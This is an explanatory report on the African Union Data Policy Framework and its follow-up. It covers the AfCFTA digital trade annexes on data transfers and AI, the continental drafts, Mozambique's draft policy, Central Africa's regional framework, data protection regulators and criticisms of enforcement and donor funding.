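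The rule depends on where a company is established and does business, and does not require African ownership. An American platform's Kenyan subsidiary could apparently rely on it if the subsidiary had substantial operations in Kenya. The AfCFTA Secretariat's *AfCFTA Digital Trade Annexes* (2025) use an ownership test of more than 50 per cent to decide which enterprises count as African-owned for preferential treatment, but the annex on data transfers does not repeat this test. Free movement of data within Africa could therefore help large foreign firms as much as local ones.

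#### Exceptions

The annex on cross-border data transfers lets a state restrict transfers in three situations:

- The state is pursuing a legitimate public policy objective, such as security, public order, public morals or public health. The list is open-ended.
- The receiving state lacks a data protection law and the standards in the annex.
- The data is sensitive, a category that includes health, genetic, biometric and financial data.

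In each case the restriction must not discriminate arbitrarily, serve as disguised protectionism or go further than necessary. These conditions matter most for the public policy exception, because a government could describe almost any localisation rule as a security measure. Another state could challenge such a rule through the AfCFTA's dispute procedure, but a company would have to persuade its government to bring the case.

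The exception covers records like M-Pesa's because financial data counts as sensitive. When digital trade requires a transfer of sensitive data, the state must allow it if one of five conditions is met, such as comparable protection in the receiving country or the person's consent. The annex joins the conditions with "or", so consent alone appears to be enough even if the receiving country's law is weak. The rule therefore relies heavily on consent, although the framework expresses distrust of it.

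#### How the result compares with the framework

| The framework's request | The protocol and its annexes |
|---|---|
| Data flows freely within Africa | Yes, for digital trade between participating states |
| Minimum standards for personal data | Yes: seven principles, individual rights, a regulator and notice of serious breaches |
| Common criteria for adequacy | Partly: shared standards, but no body to decide whether a country meets them |
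| Reciprocity | Partly: states protect incoming data as they protect their own, but may recognise another's rules unilaterally |
| Portability | Yes for personal data; for other data, mainly a promise to cooperate |
| Access to companies' non-personal data | No licensing duty; states promote data sharing and open standards |
| Limits on intellectual property in data | No; the annex on new technologies refers to the separate intellectual property protocol |

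The protocol and its transfers annex include much of what the framework recommended on data flows, but little of what it recommended on opening up company data. Article 22 of the annex, on data for development, reproduces parts of the framework almost word for word, including its call for shared infrastructure to host advanced technologies. It also creates a continental forum much like the data innovation forum the framework proposed. The protocol would go further than the framework on data localisation, turning its advice against broad localisation into a legal prohibition with exceptions.

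The annex partly addresses the drafters' doubts about trade agreements, because it requires each participating state to have a data protection law and a regulator as well as to let data cross its borders. But the transfer rules exclude data held by or for governments, except information that governments make public. The rules would therefore not cover a public hospital's patient records or most of the data in the health agreements with the United States.

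Taxation also remains largely unsettled. The protocol bans customs duties on digital products sent electronically from other participating states but lets governments impose internal taxes on them. It does not create the coordinated tax system or the data fund.

A paper from the African School on Internet Governance (AfriSIG) examines how to harmonise the protocol and the framework. It identifies challenges and proposes solutions for two of the protocol's annexes, on data transfers and access to source code.

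#### Adoption and ratification

Heads of state adopted the protocol's eight annexes at the AU's 38th summit in mid-February 2025. The AfCFTA Secretariat's *African Union Adopts Eight Annexes to the AfCFTA Protocol on Digital Trade* is dated 16 January, which is probably an error.

The protocol needs 22 ratifications to take effect. It had not reached this number by April 2026, according to Biometric Update's *AU Protocol on Digital Trade expected to boost DPI in Africa*. The exact count is uncertain. The University of Cape Town's *Trade Talks Africa* (2026) reports that 22 countries had "yet to sign" in February, but this may be a garbled reference to the number of ratifications required. The AfCFTA Secretariat's *AfCFTA Digital Trade Forum Closes in Lagos with Eight Calls to Action* (2026) reports that Nigeria's trade minister, Jumoke Oduwole, renewed her country's commitment to the protocol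 at the forum in July, where officials urged governments to carry out continental commitments at the national level.

Once the protocol takes effect, states have five years to align their laws with it. Even if it took effect at the start of 2027, they would have until 2032, two years after the AU's target date for a Digital Single Market. Practical obstacles would also remain after ratification. In *Realizing Africa’s digital trade potential under the AfCFTA*, Signé and Munyati (2026) find that investors are already succeeding in payments and online marketplaces, but they count poor infrastructure among the main barriers to growth.

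### AI in the framework

The framework mentions AI mostly as one of several technologies that use a lot of data, and has no chapter on it. It predates ChatGPT, which made large language models widely known in late 2022. Still, a few of its provisions are directly relevant to how companies build AI systems.

The African Union Data Policy Framework recommends, in a single line, changing intellectual property law so that AI can use data. Developers train models on large numbers of texts, images or records, and where copyright covers even simple compilations, they may need permission from many owners. The framework does not say whether the change should cover commercial use, whether creators should be paid, or whether foreign companies should benefit on the same terms as local ones. The last question matters because the framework also raises the concern that outsiders will exploit and appropriate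 African data, and a broad copyright exception could make that easier.

The framework's recommendations also call for governments to keep restrictions on data processing clear and limited, so that they do not obstruct low-risk processing for AI training, but the recommendations do not define low risk. Rainfall readings would presumably qualify, unlike psychiatric notes, but much training data, such as public social media posts, falls between the two. Large-scale training also conflicts with the framework's principles of data minimisation and use limitation.

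The framework recommends that the AU and its partners support regional and continental infrastructure for machine learning to make AI development affordable. Few African countries could use the full capacity of a large computing centre, so sharing one would spread the cost. Sharing would also require data to cross borders, which is one reason the data transfer rules matter for AI.

On AI, the framework focuses mainly on data justice for people missing from datasets. Many Africans do not use the services that generate training data. A credit model trained on mobile-money records, for example, might reject a woman who shares her husband's phone because she has no payment history of her own. Collecting more data about excluded groups could make the model fairer, but it would also expose them to more surveillance and to data leaks.

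The protocol's annexes would give regulators some means to investigate such cases. A state generally may not demand a program's source code as a condition of sale, but a regulator may require access to code or an algorithm for a specific investigation or to prevent arbitrary discrimination. A separate power to obtain personal data for investigations could be as useful, because bias often comes from the training data.

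### The Continental AI Strategy and what followed

The AU adopted its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, for implementation in 2025–2030. *AfCFTA Digital Trade Protocol*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, lists the strategy's five aims: to maximise AI's benefits, build capabilities, minimise risks, stimulate investment and foster cooperation. The capabilities that countries need include datasets, computing power and skills, and the strategy relies on the Data Policy Framework to govern the datasets. This gives the framework's general advice on data quality and sharing a more specific purpose, since governments now need data good enough to train models for African languages and conditions.

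The annex on emerging technologies, which heads of state adopted seven months later, would add binding rules for AI used in digital trade. States would have to treat AI systems from other participating countries no worse than their own, adopt standards for safe and ethical use, and try to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new products under a regulator's supervision.

These policies do not fit together well. The emerging-technologies annex applies most of the transfers annex's privacy rules to AI, including one that stops companies from combining personal data from different services without consent unless digital trade requires it. The framework presents combining and repurposing data as a main source of value and recommends leeway for low-risk AI training, but the annex has no exemption for such training. A lender training a credit model on both payment and phone records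 would probably need each customer's consent, even if a regulator considered the risk low.

The annex's list of transfer rules that apply to AI also omits the article on data for development, which contains the framework's language on shared infrastructure and on access to data for African researchers. The annex therefore applies the restrictions on data to AI, but not the provision most useful to local AI developers. Those developers could still rely on the article, which binds the same states.

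The timetables do not match either. The AI strategy runs until 2030, but states may not have to align their laws with the protocol until 2032 or later. Until then, a developer who needs health or language data from several countries will have to comply with each country's rules.

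## What have the African Union and its members done to carry it out?

National governments must do most of the work of carrying out the framework, with support from the AU Commission and the regional blocs. By December 2026 the Commission had drafted three more detailed continental texts, Central African officials had agreed on a regional framework, and seven countries had worked on national policies in a programme with European funding. Few of these texts had clearly got further than validation, a workshop at which officials and experts review a draft and try to agree on its contents. A validated text has no official status until a government or an AU organ adopts it.

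### The five phases

Section 5.6 of the framework divides implementation into five phases.

| Phase | Main tasks | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Adoption | Adopt the framework; design a monitoring system; create or empower a central AU mechanism for data | Member states adopt; the Commission does the rest |
| 2. Buy-in | Check the framework against other continental and international texts, and approach the bodies responsible for them | Mainly the Commission, with help from the regional blocs, the AU's development agency (AUDA-NEPAD) and Smart Africa, an alliance of governments |
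| 3. Support for preconditions | Develop broadband and the rules for it | Regional blocs, AUDA-NEPAD, Smart Africa and the continental telecom and postal unions |
| 4. Domestication | Consult at home, secure agreement, write laws, set up regulators and allocate money | Member states |
| 5. Collaboration | Negotiate in international bodies, monitor members' progress and answer requests for help | Member states, the Commission and regional bodies |

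The drafters call the phases "not strictly linear" and expect phases 2 and 3 to run alongside domestication. A country can pass a data law while telecom companies are still laying cable, and waiting would disadvantage people who are already online. Monitoring also spans several phases, since the Commission designs the system in phase 1 but has little to measure until governments act in phase 4.

The plan is only an outline. It puts the budget last among the steps for adopting the framework nationally, so a government that followed them in order would create a regulator before deciding how to pay for it. The final item refers member states to continental activities in "Section 10", but the document has only five sections.

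### What the plan left for later

After the Executive Council's endorsement, the Commission was to write an action plan with short-, medium- and long-term steps, matched to how advanced each country was. It is unclear whether the Commission has done so. Panafrican News Agency's report on the Commission's follow-up work in December 2025 does not mention one, but that omission is only weak evidence that no plan exists.

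The framework also calls for indicators and targets but supplies none. An earlier programme of the African Union, the European Union and the International Telecommunication Union had already produced a method for assessing how closely national laws on data protection and localisation match, and the African Union described it as ready to use. The method compares legal texts, so it could not show whether a country has opened up its public data or whether its regulator investigates complaints.

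The central mechanism was supposed to coordinate data standards and help states that asked for support. The Data Governance in Africa Initiative, a project that the Commission, AUDA-NEPAD and the German agency GIZ run together, now does part of this job. It helps governments write national policies and organised the work on the continental drafts. The German development ministry and the European Union support it. This arrangement is close to the plan, because the framework allowed the AU to empower an existing body instead of creating a new one, but the project can end if its funding runs out.

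The AU's own money looks unlikely to replace it soon. In February 2026 the Executive Council decided that hiring and other new spending across the Union must be gradual and depend on approved funds, according to the African Union's *Decisions* (2026).

### The three continental drafts

The Commission's most direct follow-up is a set of three texts. Experts from member states and regional blocs met to review and finalise them at a validation workshop in Addis Ababa on 1–4 December 2025.

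The Data Categorisation and Sharing Framework would set common standards for protecting sensitive and critical data while allowing responsible use of the rest. A researcher could then combine malaria maps from two neighbouring countries, which is impossible if one health ministry publishes its maps and the other keeps its own confidential.

The Cross-Border Data Flow Framework would create what Panafrican News Agency calls "collaborative trust mechanisms" for moving data between member states. The 2022 framework called for both texts, by name or nearly so, and told AU members to decide which African body should manage the transfer system. Choosing that body is politically harder than writing principles, because it might have to tell a government that its data protection is inadequate.

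The Continental Open Data Strategy would guide governments in publishing public data for reuse, including in AI development. It is based more loosely on the 2022 framework, which recommended that each state adopt an open data policy and that support for existing African data portals continue.

The final versions were to draw on the workshop's results and then go to the AU's policy organs, presumably the communications ministers followed by the Executive Council, as the framework had. The ministers' committee held its fifth ordinary session in November 2023 and did not hold its sixth until 26–29 October 2026, in Gabon.

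It is unclear whether the ministers meeting in Gabon adopted any of the three drafts. *África demanda acelerar implementación de compromisos digitales* (Romero Rams, 2026) reports that they called for faster implementation of digital commitments and collective action towards a single digital market. Lerato Mataboge, the AU commissioner for infrastructure and energy, asked for more investment in cross-border fibre, regional data centres and cloud infrastructure, and for cooperation on data governance. The article does not mention the drafts. Channel Africa's *AU ICT Ministers call for accelerated digital investment in Gabon* also leads with the call for investment.

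If the ministers approved the drafts, the Executive Council could next endorse them at its January 2027 session. If not, the wait could be long, since the ministers' last two ordinary sessions were almost three years apart, though they could shorten it by calling a special session. The AU's health data framework is at a similar stage, validated but not yet adopted.

### Mozambique's draft policy

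Mozambique shows how domestication works. Before domestication began there, *Cross-border data flows in Africa* (Musoni, Karkare and Teevan, 2024) named Mozambique, Senegal and Nigeria as countries whose national agendas did not match the AU's strategy, each for its own reasons.

Work on a national policy started in July 2025 with support from the Data Governance in Africa Initiative. According to GIZ's *The Strategic Leap of Unifying Data Governance Frameworks in Africa*, the organisers first combined training on data governance with meetings of public institutions, technical experts, development partners and people from outside the state. The participants then discussed the contents of the country's first National Data Governance Policy and a strategy for implementing it. They concentrated on how institutions could share data more safely, which institution should be responsible for what,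 and how to get more public benefit from data that ministries kept to themselves.

A final validation workshop took place in Maputo in December 2025. Getting from the first meetings to an agreed draft had taken about five months, which is quick for a policy that affects every ministry. Mozambique had followed the AU plan's steps of consulting and seeking agreement at home, but it still had to give the policy legal effect and pay for it.

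GIZ describes the country as moving towards its first policy but does not report that the government has approved it, so the policy appears to be still a validated draft. GIZ also calls the process inclusive, but it helps run the programme. A better test will be whether ministries start to share data under the new rules, which could take years.

### Other countries

Six other countries have worked with the same programme: Burundi, the Democratic Republic of Congo, The Gambia, Lesotho, Sierra Leone and South Africa.

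Sierra Leone's communications minister, Salima Bah, told an Internet Governance Forum session in June 2025 that data had gone from an "afterthought" for many African governments to a central concern. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #56 Shaping Africas Digital Future a Forum on Data Governance* (2025) reports that she credited her country's recent progress to dedicated institutions and the president's backing. She also acknowledged that small economies sometimes turn to "more draconian approaches" because they have so little power over large technology companies. Bah was describing her own government, and her account covers the conditions for success more than the results.

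Kenya passed its Data Protection Act in 2019 and had a regulator to enforce it before the framework came out in 2022, so the framework cannot have caused either. In June 2026, the regulator explained to officials from six other countries how it applies the act.

Ghana and Angola are revising their data protection laws, and some of their proposals may not fit the framework. Future of Privacy Forum's *Africa's Data Protection Reforms* reports that Ghana is looking to write property rights over personal data into law. This is closer to the consumer property rights in Jones and Tonetti's economic model than to the framework's data protection principles. Angola proposes to restrict data scraping, the automated copying of data from websites, and to require organisations involved in AI systems to guard against discrimination. The discrimination rule fits the framework's concern with data justice,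 but a broad limit on scraping could conflict with its advice to leave room for low-risk AI training.

### Central Africa's regional framework

The Economic Community of Central African States (ECCAS) is working on a regional data governance framework. Twenty-seven participants, including officials from its member states, met in Douala, Cameroon, from 31 August to 4 September 2026 to shape it. The UN Economic Commission for Africa's *ECA and partners advance ECCAS regional data governance framework* (2026) lists the European Union, GIZ and AUDA-NEPAD as partners and describes the programme as a way to strengthen implementation of the AU framework.

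Thirty representatives then validated the text in Brazzaville on 19–20 October. It has six parts:

- laws and regulation;
- institutions;
- shared infrastructure and technical standards;
- cross-border data flows;
- financing, cooperation and training;
- the economic value of data, including businesses run by young people.

The regional text also proposes specific uses, which the AU framework mostly leaves to others. One is a digital certificate of origin, which proves where goods were made. If customs officers in Gabon could check a Cameroonian exporter's certificate against a trusted database, they could apply the right tariff without waiting for paper. This is a good first project because governments and traders would notice if it worked, and it needs much less sensitive data than a shared health system.

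The roadmap runs for 36 months. ECCAS and its members are to lay the institutional and legal foundations in the first six months, put regional mechanisms into operation by month 24, and consolidate them in the final year. If the roadmap began in October 2026, it would end in October 2029, shortly before the AU's target date for a Digital Single Market.

At the June 2025 forum, Wakabi Wairagala of CIPESA, an African digital rights organisation, argued that harmonisation would be easier within regional blocs such as the East African Community than across the whole continent. A smaller group of neighbours has fewer legal systems to reconcile and more trade to gain from doing so. But the Future of Privacy Forum finds that the blocs have historically had minimal influence on national data protection laws and will need new ways to persuade governments. Mactar Seck of the UN Economic Commission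 for Africa said in Brazzaville that implementation would require clear responsibilities, national ownership, lasting finance and monitoring. The AU's plan left much the same things for later.

### The regulators' roadmap for 2026–2030

National data protection authorities have their own roadmap for 2026–2030, which representatives from 24 countries adopted in Abidjan in May 2026 at the ninth conference of the African Network of Personal Data Protection Authorities. Njoya (2026), in *African Privacy Regulators Target AI and Cybersecurity*, reports that the representatives called for stronger national authorities, better coordination and stricter ways of making companies and public institutions comply. They also discussed how to adapt rules to AI, biometrics and digital finance.

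The regulators urged states to treat data protection as a matter of digital sovereignty, not just of law or administration. This may help the regulators win political attention and larger budgets, but it adds to the tension between defending the state's control of data and protecting citizens from the state.

The AU framework had given this network a larger role by asking the Commission to work with it on a body that would oversee transfers of personal data within Africa. Njoya's account of the Abidjan roadmap mentions coordination but no such body. The regulators can share methods and agree on a common position, but parliaments and finance ministries decide the regulators' powers and funding. Tech & Biz News NG reported that fragmented national law was also a theme of the conference, where experts argued that the continent's trade goals depend on unifying it.

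### How many countries have laws, and why

The drafters' estimate that 32 member states had rules on personal data is out of date. ECDPM's *Looking into the crystal ball*, written after the Malabo Convention took effect in 2023, counts 18 African countries without a data protection law, which would leave 37 with one. By November 2024, 38 countries had one, according to Okolo's *Operationalizing Comprehensive Data Governance in Africa* (2024).

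That is an increase of six in a little under three years, though some of it may come from differences in what each author counted. At the same pace, the remaining 17 countries would not all have laws until the early 2030s. *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa*, a November 2026 survey by Okolo, Abiero and Musoni, still describes progress as uneven. It covers laws, national data strategies and AI strategies in every African region.

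A law does not guarantee a working regulator, and working regulators are harder to count than laws. The 24 countries represented at the Abidjan conference are a rough guide at best, since an authority can send a delegate without having the staff to inspect a company. National data strategies are separate from privacy laws, and a country can have a good privacy law but no plan for sharing public data. Mozambique's draft strategy is meant to fill that gap.

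The framework should not be credited with all six additional laws. Governments often take years to pass a data protection law, so some of these were probably under way before 2022. Governments also had other reasons to legislate. Okolo and colleagues point to competition between the United States and China and to the "Brussels Effect", in which EU rules spread because other countries want to do business with Europe. The Future of Privacy Forum lists AI and compatibility with international rules among the reasons for reform.

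TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor* (2026) describes governments adding AI rules to new or existing data protection laws because a separate AI law would take too long. Governments worried about chatbots had enough reason to make these reforms without the framework, though the reforms may resemble the flexible regulation it calls for.

Similar wording is weak evidence that the framework shaped a national law, because the framework borrows from the GDPR and the law may have done so too. Records of officials using the framework while they wrote a policy are better evidence. Such records exist for the three continental drafts, the ECCAS text and Mozambique's draft, all of which their organisers present as ways of carrying out the framework or aligning with it. Even in these cases, European funding may have mattered as much as the framework's text, because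 it paid for the meetings where officials discussed the framework.

### Criticisms and replies

From the start, CIPESA expected notable challenges in implementing the framework, though it praised it for taking account of African countries' limited capacity and drawing on lessons from 30 years of attempts to harmonise official statistics.

The framework's most obvious weakness is that nobody can penalise a state for ignoring it, and national enforcement is often poor too. At the June 2025 forum, the incoming head of Research ICT Africa named fragmented legislation and weak enforcement among the main gaps, and said that policies paid too little attention to users and inequality. Her criticism is more credible because her own organisation had helped to produce the framework. The slow ratification of the Malabo Convention suggests that a binding treaty would not necessarily have done better.

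Kojo Boakye, Meta's vice president for public policy in Africa, said that differing national laws and overlapping regulators make it hard for companies to operate across the continent, and that enforcement should aim to improve data governance rather than raise revenue. Meta has an interest in fewer fines, but the framework does suggest that regulators could be funded partly by money they raise themselves. A regulator that depended on fines to pay salaries would have a reason to focus on cases that bring large penalties instead of those that involve serious harm.

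Peer learning has been the main response to criticism that regulators are weak. In June 2026 officials from Kenya, Lesotho, Liberia, Malawi, Nigeria, Somalia and South Africa spent five days in Nairobi comparing how they apply data protection laws, inform the public and respond to breaches. GIZ's *From Policy to Practice* argues that without such exchanges, new authorities have to learn by trial and error. A regulator handling its first large breach would benefit from knowing what its Kenyan counterpart asked a company after a breach, and in what order. But these exchanges cannot give a regulator inspectors or protect it from a minister who wants an investigation stopped.

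Because countries differ in readiness, the framework calls for progressive realisation, meaning that each country meets the framework's demands as its resources allow. This is reasonable for data centres and digital identity systems, which a poor country cannot build at once. It also makes failure hard to identify, because a government can always say that it is still making progress. The African Union limits this excuse by listing steps that do not depend on a country's wealth or technology, so critics could fairly judge even the poorest governments on them. These steps include making regulators independent, consulting openly on policy and ratifying the Malabo Convention.

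Bitange Ndemo, Kenya's ambassador to the European Union, told the June 2025 forum that African governments were regulating data before they understood what it could do for people, and should show citizens practical benefits first. Digital Watch reports that he wanted to reconsider the AU's "data protection framework", which could mean the Malabo Convention or the Data Policy Framework. His objection fits the convention better, since the Data Policy Framework is largely about creating value from data. But it is a fair criticism of implementation, because most of the visible results so far are laws, drafts and workshops.

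The objection that this work relies on German and European money is harder to answer. GIZ supported the drafting of the framework, and Germany and the EU have since supported the continental drafts, national policies, the ECCAS process and the Nairobi exchange. The EU also promotes its own data rules abroad and has a commercial interest in African rules that resemble them. None of this shows that European officials dictated any text, and African governments can still reject the drafts. But the framework advises states to choose politically neutral partnerships and avoid foreign interference. A government with few data experts may also find it difficult to question a draft that its donor paid for.

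Donors can also change their priorities, as the United States did when it dismantled USAID. In February 2026, the Executive Council asked for a full list of AU staff paid from external and non-African sources, along with the steps taken to address the situation. It also told AU bodies to make their agreements with partners more binding, so that priorities do not shift during approved programmes. The AU is trying to build its own expertise through a fellowship, which GIZ also supports. The fellowship has placed 42 young technologists in AU offices since 2021, including 12 in April 2026.
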